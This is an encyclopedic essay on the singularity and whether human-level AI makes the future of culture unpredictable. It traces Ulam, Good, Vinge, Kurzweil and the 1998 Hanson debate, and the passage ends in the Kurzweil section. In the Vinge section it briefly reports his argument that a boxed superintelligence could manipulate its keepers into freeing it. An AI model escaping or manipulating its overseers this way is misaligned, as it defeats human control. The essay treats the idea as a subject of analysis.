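# Kurzweil's technological singularity and the claim that human-level AI makes the future of human culture unpredictable

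## Where the claim comes from and what it says

The technological singularity is a supposed future period in which artificial intelligence (AI), or very fast technical change in general, transforms human life. A well-known claim about it is that nobody living before machines reach or pass human intelligence can forecast what human society and culture will become afterward. Human-level AI means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. A person in 2026 might try to predict whether people will still marry, who will make paintings, what churches will teach and what political parties will argue about forty years after such AI arrives. According to the claim, these predictions would be worth very little, for a reason that did not apply to someone in 1830 guessing at the effects of the railway.

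People usually associate the claim with two Americans, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Their views differed, and neither man originated the idea.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" appears in an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to found game theory and the theory of computing and who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, published in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not go on.

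The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase of von Neumann, and it comes without an argument. Ulam does not mention thinking machines in it or openly claim that the future is unpredictable, since affairs that cannot continue might still be followed by something foreseeable. The remark was connected to culture from the start, because Ulam places it straight after von Neumann's worry that civilization might stop valuing abstract science and that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future." The term "essential singularity" may matter too. In mathematics, it means a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, and so does not approach any one value or infinity. Ulam does not record whether von Neumann meant anything so exact.

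The British statistician Irving John Good introduced machines into the argument. He reasoned in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the better-known version of the argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

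Good admitted ignorance only about the engineering of later machines. Earlier machines would design them, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But Good readily made predictions about society in the 1959 report: machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, people would no longer need to work, and the result would be either a utopia or the extermination of the human race.

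Vinge joined the two strands by making smarter minds the cause of the failure of foresight. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* "my first in-print fling at the Singularity." According to the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who quotes the column in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that nobody could see into, any more than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole," and people would no longer be able to understand the world.

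Ten years later, Vinge added a timeline in a talk at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterward. Vinge also noted that von Neumann, by contrast, seemed to have had ordinary progress in mind, not superhuman intellect.

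Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a much wider readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. He bases his case on the law of accelerating returns, the thesis that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. He describes the singularity as a break in history but still tries to forecast it.

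Heads of AI companies have since adopted this vocabulary. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk placing humanity "on the event horizon of the singularity" in February 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI declaring that June that people were already past it. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from within which nothing, not even light, can escape. Klainerman takes the metaphor to mean a point of no return. Passing such a point need not make the future unpredictable, since a skydiver who has left the plane cannot go back but can still predict the next minute fairly well.

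### One word, several ideas

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to critique Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen commented, and two weeks of open argument on a mailing list followed (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). *Singularity and Predictability*, the comment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, complains that the word "singularity" was used for at least three things. The first is verticality, a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast. The second is superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence. The third is unpredictability, or the "prediction horizon," a point in time beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can deduce directly from physics.

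Other writers have since divided the subject in similar ways. In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described three schools and named a founder for each: Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). The computer scientist Amnon Eden, who spent several years collecting essays for and against the singularity, concluded in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every careful account of it combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

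| The idea | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Eden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change becomes very fast | Verticality | Accelerating Change | Acceleration |
| Minds smarter than people appear | Superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion | Superintelligence |
| Foresight fails | Unpredictability | Event Horizon | Discontinuity |

The match in the bottom row is only approximate. Eden uses "discontinuity" to mean both a turning point in human history and an event horizon that hides what comes after, and a turning point doesn't have to be a surprise.

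Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature, some of which conflict, in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). One is infinite progress, which few if any writers find plausible. Another is the inflection point, when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow, which is nearly the opposite of what most readers picture. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* adds an older use by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote of "singular points" at which prediction becomes impossible.

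The distinctions among these ideas matter because some could be true and others false. Bostrom asked whether, if Verticality and Superintelligence came true but Unpredictability did not, people should say that there had been no singularity, or that there had been one and Vinge was mistaken about its nature. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden counts among the most powerful critics of the singularity, does separate the ideas. He accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason, on the scale of cosmic history, to think the step to superintelligence more important than earlier steps up in complexity.

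Superintelligence could also arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg gives a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. The machines overtake people at time t = (X − a)/b, but their rate of improvement stays the same. Observers may still be surprised, because people notice differences in ability near the human level far more readily than differences well below it.

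Rapid growth can still be predictable. Consider a growth equation that Sandberg discusses, X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, X′ its rate of growth and g a constant. If φ equals 1, knowledge grows exponentially, and anyone with the starting figures can calculate its level at any later date. If φ is greater than 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. With φ = 2, for example, the solution is X = 1/(g(T − t)), which grows without limit as the time t approaches T. This is a mathematical singularity, but the formula still gives a definite value for every moment before T. The model stops working at T, but another model might still work afterward. Vinge did not require infinite growth. His slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describe a mathematical singularity as a place where some regularity disappears, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

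A true prediction horizon can arise even without superintelligence. The later version of Sandberg's survey includes a formal model by Hamacher in which supply and demand alternately set the price and quantity of a product. For some supply and demand curves, prices become chaotic, so small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of today's market grow exponentially until the forecast is worthless.

Historical data on growth can show whether change is speeding up, but Sandberg thinks such data can probably neither support nor dispute the existence of a prediction horizon. Even a steep rise in computing power is evidence only about Verticality, so the claim of unpredictability needs a separate argument.

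### How much the claim asserts

Even the failure of foresight comes in different strengths, and people who defend the claim often slide between them.

The strong claim is that nobody can know anything useful about the future beyond the threshold. Bostrom's Unpredictability is almost the same claim. He called it "a very strong claim" because it means that such knowledge is unavailable, not just that people happen to lack it. He pointed out that if nobody can anticipate how present actions will affect the world after the singularity, nobody has a reason to try to make the singularity go well. Sandberg, quoted by the writer Damien Broderick in the same volume, complained that the strong claim ends discussions just as "It is the Will of God" does.

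Bostrom also offered a counterexample, predicting that a superintelligence would probably begin to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If that forecast is sound, the strong claim is false as a general statement. A narrower version about culture alone could still be true, since predicting the spread of spacecraft doesn't help anyone predict marriage customs or music.

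The weak claim is that the future past the threshold is harder to understand or forecast than the future was after past advances, but not impossible to forecast. Vinge (1998) came close to this claim in *Singularity*, when he summarized the position in a message that Hanson forwarded to the mailing list on September 16. He wrote that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible outcome if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past." Elsewhere in the exchange, he called the weak claim very credible but admitted an intuition in favor of the strong one.

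The uniqueness claim is that AI makes society and culture less predictable in a way, or to a degree, that no earlier technology did. It differs from the weak claim, though the two are easy to confuse because both compare AI with the past. Someone who thinks human-level AI will obscure the future more than the railway did, but only about as much as farming did, accepts the weak claim for most comparisons and rejects uniqueness. Someone could also accept the strong claim and reject uniqueness, arguing that the first farmers were equally unable to foresee cities, taxes and written law.

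Yudkowsky noticed the same difference in strength within his three schools, each of which has a modest core claim and a bolder one. He argued that the modest claims support each other, while the bold ones tend to conflict. For example, extending Kurzweil's curves past the arrival of superhuman intelligence means forecasting a period that, according to the bold version of Vinge's view, cannot be forecast.

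### The four steps

The full claim, that human-level AI makes the future of human culture unpredictable as no earlier invention did, needs four things to be true.

1. There is a threshold. Human-level AI, or superintelligence soon after it, marks a fairly definite break, and not just a further stretch of a gradual slope.
2. The future past that threshold is unpredictable, in either the strong or the weak sense.
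3. The same was not true of earlier inventions. People before printing, steam or electricity could foresee the social results better than people today can foresee the results of AI.
4. The effect reaches culture and not only technology.

Good and Vinge reasoned about machines that surpass people, but the claim as people commonly repeat it sets the threshold at machines that only equal them. The argument therefore needs a way for AI to get from human level to well above it, which Good's intelligence explosion provides. Without an explosion or some other quick route, human-level AI would add many capable workers to the world but no minds beyond people's understanding.

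The move from technology to culture is the step that defenders most often leave unstated. Vinge's 1998 summary concerns "forms of progress," which most naturally means science and engineering. People's lives can be easy to understand even when the engineering they rely on is not. Hardly anyone who owns a phone could explain how its processor works, but it is easy to describe what they do with it. A further argument is needed to show that machines nobody understands would lead to weddings, hymns and elections nobody could have foreseen. That argument would have to address how culture depends on technology and on who, or what, is making the decisions.

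The full claim needs all four steps to hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If the threshold has an 80 percent chance, and each later step has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the full claim has about a 41 percent chance.

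## Vinge's argument that people cannot foresee a world run by smarter minds

Vinge's *Omni* column of 1983 filled a single page. He made the fuller case ten years later, in the essay he wrote for the NASA symposium. Vinge (1993) did not lay that essay out as a formal argument, so a reader has to collect the premises from different parts of it. Put in order, the reasoning runs like this:

1. People will create minds greater than human ones.
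2. Those minds, and no longer people, will then drive events.
3. A lesser mind cannot model a much greater one.
4. Therefore people who live before the change cannot forecast what comes after it.

### The premises

Vinge described four ways the first premise could come true, any one of which would be enough. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network might do so together with its users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they counted as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. He based his estimate of the timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

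Vinge accepted that machines smarter than people might never be built. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, he wrote, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and hardware might stop improving before it could produce a smarter mind. But he ruled out a collective decision to stop, because every advance in automation brings a competitive advantage, "economic, military, even artistic," and a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first.

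Vinge disagreed with Good on the second premise. Good had called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He considered two ways of keeping it a tool. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed locking it up and examining whatever it produced. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. He thought that over some years of their own time, they could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set them free. The other way is to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to work would also make the machine less able,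 so human competition would favor the unrestricted models.

Those arguments concern control, and they would matter even if superhuman minds were easy to predict. The claim about foresight depends on the third premise, which applies to only some superhuman minds. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity," a mind like a person's running at very high speed, from "strong superhumanity," a mind that is better in kind and not only faster. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

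This matters for the popular version of the claim, which sets the threshold at human-level AI. An AI that thinks as people do but a thousand times faster is only weakly superhuman. Its builders could not keep up with it, but it would have the same kinds of thoughts they do. Vinge accepted something close to this in 1998, when he discussed uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He wrote that if the uploads only ran faster, they would not become much greater within themselves, although outsiders would still see a form of superhumanity.

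Vinge's conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that nobody can forecast a world without modeling the minds that run it. Much of the later dispute was about whether this assumption is true.

### The wall and the rise of humankind

Vinge drew his first piece of evidence from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to stick to real science, have to write specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them, he wrote, felt "an opaque wall across the future." They had once been able to set their most extravagant inventions millions of years away, but now careful extrapolation led to the unknowable much sooner. Even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a time after human beings.

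This testimony has some weight, because these writers extrapolate for a living. But a novel, unlike a forecast, needs characters whose wishes a reader can share, and a future may lack such characters while remaining easy to describe in other ways. Damien Sullivan, who debated Vinge's idea with Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) on a mailing list, imagined people dissolving into a soup of thinking abilities. He wrote that a storyteller would be unable to portray such a future, even if an economist observed only a modest increase in national income.

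A more charitable reading of the wall appears in a July 1998 post to the same list, which takes Vinge's worry to be that people would be unable to imagine the possibilities at all. The writer remarked that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, nor could people in 1898 predict 1998, and science fiction is routinely wrong about the future. But a forecaster who lists ten outcomes and picks the wrong one is better placed than a forecaster whose list leaves out what actually happens. Nobody can tell which possibilities are missing from a list just by inspecting it, so a writer who hits the wall can't know whether the obstacle is the subject or the writer's own imagination.

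Vinge said he could only offer analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity, and he compared it to the rise of humankind. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tries out each variation on living creatures. People can run "what if's" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. In Vinge's view, machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would start a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

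Here Vinge offers a mechanism for rapid change, but it gives less support to the claim about foresight, because a fast process can be predictable. The comparison with animals is also an odd test of forecasting, since chimpanzees do not make predictions about things like human civilization. The rise of humankind shows how much a new kind of mind can change the world, but not how well a species that already thinks about the distant future could anticipate its successors.

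### The goldfish

In the best-known part of his case, Vinge compared people among posthumans to goldfish among people, "permanently clueless" about the world around them. A posthuman, in this literature, is a being descended from humans or made by them that has gone far beyond human abilities. The comparison is not in the 1993 essay. It seems to come from a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Kelly (2010) later put on his own website as *Singular Visionary*. In the same interview, Vinge said that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond the singularity, a remark included in Elon University's collection of predictions. He was still using the comparison in 2008. In a conversation published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon.

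The analogy distinguishes not knowing about something from being unable to understand it. A villager in 1500 knew nothing about telephones, but a visitor could have explained in an hour that they let people talk to someone in the next town. Nobody can explain a telephone to a goldfish. With earlier technologies, people were like the villager, who did not know what was coming but could have understood it. If AI puts them in the goldfish's position, it does something no earlier technology did. So the analogy, if sound, supports both the uniqueness claim and the strong claim.

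Vinge's conclusion follows from his assumption that the gap between people and their successors is like the gap between fish and people, but whether that comparison is sound is the question in dispute. The conclusion also depends on the choice of animal. A dog that sees its owner pick up the leash expects a walk, and is usually right. If Vinge had chosen dogs instead of fish, the same form of argument would have suggested a future that people could partly foresee.

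Bostrom, in his comment for Hanson's discussion, found a second ambiguity. People may be unable to grasp what life would feel like for a posthuman, and in that sense may be in the goldfish's position, but they can still usefully predict many things that posthumans would do.

### Minds that merge, copy and resize themselves

Vinge's remaining argument concerns the structure of minds, so it does not require people to be stupid. He expected strongly superhuman minds to exchange information far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He wrote that thinking about this gives a sense of how strange the era after the singularity would be, even if it came about benignly. In his view, even the usual ideas of good and evil assume "isolated, immutable minds" joined by narrow channels of communication.

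In the *Wired* interview, Vinge applied the idea to a single person. He said that someone who grew a million or a billion times bigger would resemble their old self about as much as an adult resembles a fertilized egg. He compared a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. The water is still quite blue after the dye is poured into a bathtub, and a little blue remains after the bath is poured into a swimming pool. Further pourings, over millions of years, would leave less and less.

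Of the supports for Vinge's argument, this one bears most directly on human culture. Many institutions rest on the assumption that people are separate and stay separate. Marriage joins two people who remain distinct, inheritance requires one person to die and another to go on living, and an election requires officials to count the voters. If a mind could split into nine parts and merge again a few days later, it would be hard to say what any of these customs meant for it.

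Yet Vinge reached this picture by extrapolating from computer networks, and he explained it in ordinary English. He thought that some ethics would survive, perhaps including a rule he attributed to Good, that one should treat one's inferiors as one would wish one's superiors to treat oneself. He also thought that knowledge, memory and thought need never be lost. He had therefore outlined part of a world that he argued people could not foresee. The example shows that familiar concepts might stop applying, but it also suggests that people can sometimes work out in advance which ones will and why. Because it concerns beings who can merge and split, it leaves open what would happen to the customs of people who remained as they are.

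### Hanson's reply: general minds and the fog

The most sustained criticism came in the 1998 discussion, which Hanson organized to examine the singularity more closely than the usual wide-ranging conversations allowed. After Vinge answered the thirteen comments, the debate moved to the mailing list of the Extropians, enthusiasts for using technology to extend human life and abilities. Good, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, all of whom Vinge had drawn on in 1993, were invited but did not comment.

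Vinge's earlier audiences had mostly doubted that anyone could make a machine equal to a human mind. He noticed that Hanson's commenters instead most often criticized his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Hanson's comment, reprinted with several others in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013), disputes the goldfish analogy. The analogy assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that each can understand only those near or below its own level. Hanson thought the sciences of mind had shown otherwise. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between systems that can express a wide range of claims and systems built for a few narrow tasks. People became the first kind when they acquired general language. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension.

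On this view, how well one mind understands the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly and how much it knows about minds, and much less on the gap in intelligence between them. Hanson allowed that understanding the most competitive future minds might take concepts nobody had yet developed. But he saw little reason to think that people could not develop these concepts unaided or learn them from an explanation, and he pointed to how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. He added that although individuals have limits, groups of people already understand things that no single member does.

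He had tried out a version of the argument that July in a post called *Incomprehensible Minds*. He proposed that people could imagine a range of possible minds, each with advantages and disadvantages, and ask which would become possible and desirable to build. The idea of an incomprehensible god implies that this work is futile because it would miss the important concepts. But older researchers in the sciences of mind complained that each generation reinvented the same concepts under new names.

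Hanson thought new kinds of mind might "somewhat thicken" the fog of possibilities that always covers the future, but he saw only a gradual fading "as usual," not a sharp horizon. With "as usual," he in effect denied the uniqueness claim, but he did not support that denial by comparing past and present forecasts.

Hanson's argument is strong against the idea that people resemble goldfish, but weaker as a defense of forecasting, because people can understand something once it is explained without having been able to foresee it. The villager of 1500 could have understood the telephone if someone had explained it, but had no chance of predicting it. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the thirteen, similarly warned that understanding does not necessarily imply predictability. If Hanson is right, posthumans would not baffle people forever, but people might still fail to predict what posthumans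 would do.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called Sullivan's appeal to generality "flat wrong." Sullivan had argued that human brains are general-purpose computers and so can understand any process a computer can carry out, if necessary by working through it with pencil and paper. Suppose that producing some output takes a machine with at least a quintillion (10^18) distinct states. The human brain, by his figure, has about 10^14 synapses (connections between nerve cells), or one for every ten thousand of those states. A person with unlimited time and paper could carry out each step but could never hold the whole process in mind. Similarly, a dog trained to push the right tokens around could run the program without understanding it.

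Following the steps of a process is different from understanding it, but forecasters seldom need to represent every state of a system. A thimbleful of air contains more than a quintillion molecules, and an engineer can predict how it will respond to pressure without tracking any of them. The example shows only that people cannot completely understand a very large process that allows no shorter summary. Yudkowsky himself wrote that the behavior people could observe might obey a few simple rules that anyone could follow, and that he might even bet on it.

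He called the second obstacle the simplicity barrier. Most of the complexity in human life comes from historical accident. A superintelligence that rebuilt the world from scratch would have no reason to keep those accidents or anything people had built on them. He therefore argued that it is a mistake to start from the present world and ask how the singularity will alter it. Someone who asks how weddings will change, for example, assumes that people will still have them.

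This argument works better for culture than the one about quintillions of states, since customs depend heavily on historical accident. But it needs the second premise in its strongest form, in which the superintelligence has both the power and a reason to start over, and does not let people keep the accidental customs they like.

### Finney's insects

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the mailing-list debate, accepted that people may be to posthumans as insects are to people. The usual conclusion is that any attempt to analyze posthumans is hopeless, because insects have no understanding of human society. Finney considered the comparison unfair, since insects may not understand anything. In the Finney and colleagues posts, he instead considers the model of the world built into insects' behavior, which lets a butterfly find flowers, avoid predators and rest when it needs to. He argues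 that the right question is whether that model works for people, in the terms the model itself uses.

Finney thought that butterflies do reasonably well by treating people as large animals to stay away from, since some people do try to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and roaches have thrived close to people without predicting anything about the richness of human behavior. He concluded that people might likewise make some simple predictions about what posthumans would do, even if they could not imagine the mental life of posthumans.

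The argument concerns Vinge's unstated assumption. A flea has no model of a human mind, but its built-in expectations about human bodies are useful to it. So a creature can have useful expectations about a world dominated by greater minds without modeling those minds. This objection to the strong claim is hard to answer.

Finney's insect example is weaker support for forecasting culture. Natural selection shaped insects' behavior over a very long time, but people have had no such experience with superhuman minds. Insects' rules also fail when people do something new, such as spraying a field with insecticide or paving it. Insects succeed by modeling the world in terms of food, danger and shelter. People also want to know what their descendants will believe, sing and vote for, and nothing in the insects' model corresponds to that.

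Nielsen's comment questions the second premise, suggesting another way human life might stay foreseeable. He defined a "Dominant AI" as one that takes control of every area in which people consider their own dominance important. Very intelligent beings, he argued, may have neither the wish nor the ability to do this. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never ran for president. People and bacteria both have good claims to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly occupy different niches. If superintelligent machines also settled in their own niche, some parts of human life would go on much as before and would be no less predictable.

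Vinge found the bacteria especially interesting and agreed that humans and superhumans might live in the same area. He added that people might not even recognize the superhumans as intelligent and might take them for another force of nature. This concession has received less attention than his remarks on unknowability, but it matters at least as much for culture, because people in such a world could continue to direct their own customs even if the machines were wholly beyond their understanding.

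### What Vinge conceded

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge called unknowability his "claim (conjecture)" and then offered a weaker version. He wrote that progress and technology in a superhuman world would, at the very least, be qualitatively different from those of the past and less knowable. He thought this "mild form" still very credible. He also included it in the two-point summary at the start of his replies, which became his official position. There, later progress is only "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier progress.

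On the goldfish comparison, Vinge fairly restated Hanson's point that any creature that thinks as well as a person could, given enough time, get a rough grasp of better minds. He wrote that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had an intuition, which he supported partly with analogies to distributed systems, in which many computers share a task. He admitted that several of his supporting points depended on assumptions about what superhuman minds would be like. Hanson granted that higher technologies might make possible "styles of cognition" radically different from the human one.

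Vinge explained more of his reasons on September 19, after Michael Lorrey, another member of the list, proposed that the singularity was really a horizon. Lorrey argued that as people improved their minds, they would see further, so the horizon would keep moving away and nobody would ever reach it. Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would see it that way. He still preferred the word "singularity," for reasons recorded in the posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged.

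Vinge gave two reasons why "horizon" seemed the wrong word for the coming change. The first was its size. The human mind was innately flexible enough to accommodate earlier technological horizons, but this change would very likely be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish," and a human being. The second was that a traveler who approaches a horizon remains the same traveler, while this change could transform the people who go through it. He compared it to a four-cell embryo growing into a child, which could be called enhancement but is too large a change for "horizon" to seem right. He also imagined today's distributed systems scaled up until some of their processes had human power or more. Such processes start, stop and combine so freely that he found it hard to picture "us" just moving along to better things.

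These reasons explain why the strong claim appealed to him, but they do not establish it. The first repeats the analogy that Hanson had disputed. The point about identity is stronger, but it only gives reason to doubt that the beings of the later era would be the same people as those who tried to forecast it. That would not by itself make them unpredictable, since a forecaster can predict something about a stranger, and parents regularly make decent guesses about a child who is still an embryo.

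Vinge's intuition still favored the strong version, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a level-headed view like Hanson's increasingly plausible. He thought the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person. The superhuman might resemble a human with extraordinarily good intuition, whose conscious self made decisions based on a vast amount of unconscious work. Vinge called this fairly imaginable and noted that it extends the human situation, since the conscious part of a person is probably a small part of what goes on in the brain.

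On September 7, Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though Vinge for some reason still liked the word. Hanson now saw their real disagreement as one about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that descendants who kept improving their technology for a billion years might live in a world that is very hard to envision now, but Vinge was suggesting that a change that large could take only a few years. In his next message, Vinge said that his two-point claim placed no restrictions on the form of the posthuman environment. Hanson then gave up on his plan for a focused debate, writing "O.K. Uncle." He complained that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

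That is a little unfair, since "less understandable" means more than "big." But the restatement is much weaker than the claim that made Vinge famous. It drops the assertion that nothing can be known, and it leaves out culture. It also compares future advances with past ones, so it depends on how understandable past advances were to the people who lived before them. Vinge offered no evidence on this in the exchange.

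Part of Vinge's argument is still worth taking seriously. Hanson showed that people differ from goldfish in a way that matters, and Finney showed that creatures far less intelligent than another species can still anticipate some of its behavior. But neither showed that people can anticipate the parts of a superhuman mind's behavior that matter most to them. If superhuman minds come to make the important decisions, forecasters will lose their most familiar method, which is to ask what they would do in the other party's place.

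The concession did not change how Vinge talked in public. When Blaschke later asked him to describe the singularity, Vinge said that the world afterward is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side." In 2008 he told Orban that he was probably more strongly on the side of the event horizon than most people. Such interviews present the version of the claim that Vinge held by intuition, so readers who know the claim from them may never have seen the version he was prepared to defend.

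### Planning for an unknowable future

Another objection is that the strong claim would leave nobody a reason to steer the singularity. Bostrom thought this because a person choosing between two courses of action for the sake of the future must expect them to lead to different results. A related problem, suggested by Sandberg's comparison with "the Will of God," is that inquiry ends when one answer would fit every question about the future. Hanson thought this was already happening. In his view, the word "unknowable" had become a mental block for many intelligent people, and some of Vinge's fans regularly rebuked others for analyzing what might come after the singularity. He asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

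The objection shows that it is inconsistent to hold the strong claim and also give advice, and Vinge gave a good deal of advice. It does not prove the claim false, since the future could be unknowable even if that is inconvenient for planners. In 1993 Vinge wrote that people initiate the singularity and are free to set its initial conditions, like someone who sets off an avalanche. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building AI from scratch, but he was disappointed when he looked at his own proposals. One of his reviewers had pointed out that the first amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite. These judgments assume that some beginnings lead to better outcomes than others and that people can sometimes tell which. Vinge partly acknowledged the difficulty when he added that, as with avalanches, it may not be clear what the right nudge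 is.

Vinge was more direct in his 1998 reply to Hanson. He wrote that, despite his intuition about unknowability, he liked to speculate about what superhumans might be like. It was fun, and in a soft takeoff, meaning a slow transition to superhuman intelligence rather than a very fast "hard" one, it was "a matter of life and death." He compared scenarios that did not have to agree with each other. They could suggest safer strategies and symptoms to watch for, even when he could not say which scenario was most likely to come true.

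Vinge followed his own recommendation in a 1996 essay, which he attached to his replies. He conceded that the world after people lose their lead is in a sense "beyond human knowing," then sketched it in the closing paragraph. He based the sketch on two kinds of competition that he had described earlier in the essay. Bacteria exchange genes across a very broad range of types, so even the losers in a competition contribute to later solutions. Corporations merge and split, and much of a failed company's knowledge survives elsewhere. Vinge expected superhuman minds to compete in roughly this way, with less death and more sharing than among animals.

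The appeal to a soft takeoff is reasonable for a slow transition, in which people would meet slightly superhuman minds before greatly superhuman ones and could correct their expectations along the way. But in the message of September 16, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely case. A fast transition leaves no time for corrections, so any foresight has to come beforehand, and it would be worth more than in a slow transition. Vinge did make a prediction about the fast case. He named a hard takeoff during an arms race as one of the few really deadly developments, because two states that each believed final victory would go to the first to achieve superintelligence would take very big chances in the last hours. This prediction gives governments a reason to avoid such a race.

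## Kurzweil's version: a break in history that can still be forecast

Kurzweil approvingly quotes Vinge's comparison with the rise of humankind, but he defines "singularity" differently. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes it as a future period when technology will change so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed." This definition includes neither superhuman minds nor a limit on foresight. It does cover culture, since he expects the change to affect every institution, "from sexuality to spirituality," and the ideas that give meaning to people's lives.

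*Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* calls this vaguer than earlier uses of the term, which referred to the arrival of superintelligence and the inability to predict what comes after it. The criticism is fair, because Kurzweil does not say how fast or how deep the change has to be. His account rests on two other ideas, the speed of progress and the merger of people with their machines.

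### The merger

In Vinge's argument, the difficulty comes from the gap between human and machine minds. Kurzweil expects people to close the gap by joining the machines. In *The Six Epochs* he describes molecule-scale robots, called nanobots, that would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with its neurons. The biological part of a person's mind would stay the same size while the machine part at least doubled in power every year, so the machine part would eventually do most of the thinking. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil expects people in the 2030s to connect the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, to computers in the cloud. AI would then be an extension of people rather than a competitor.

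He places the merger in a history of the universe with six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. Each epoch uses the information processing of the one before to create the next. The singularity begins with the fifth. This scheme fits poorly with the uniqueness claim, because it makes the coming change one more step in a long series. Kurzweil thinks the step will be much faster and larger than earlier ones, but he still calls it "the next step in evolution."

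Kurzweil also uses the merger to answer the objection that people will at some point be unable to think fast enough to keep progress accelerating. He agrees that this is true of "unenhanced" people, those without machine additions to their brains. But he asks what a thousand scientists could do if each were a thousand times more intelligent than scientists today and worked a thousand times faster. One calendar year would be like a millennium to them, and they would use some of it to make themselves even more intelligent.

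Kurzweil presents the merger as a result of technological trends, but his forecast is also a prediction about culture, because the merger depends on what people will want inside their heads, what parents will allow for their children, and what governments and religious authorities will permit. Kurzweil acknowledges that some people wish to stay unenhanced. If many did, the gap that Vinge described would separate them from their enhanced neighbors.

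### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil expects such rapid change because of the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes this law as a series of feedback loops. An evolutionary process uses the best methods from one stage to produce the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. As the process becomes more cost-effective, it attracts more resources, which raises the rate of exponential growth itself. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, and a new method takes over. Kurzweil calls this a paradigm shift.

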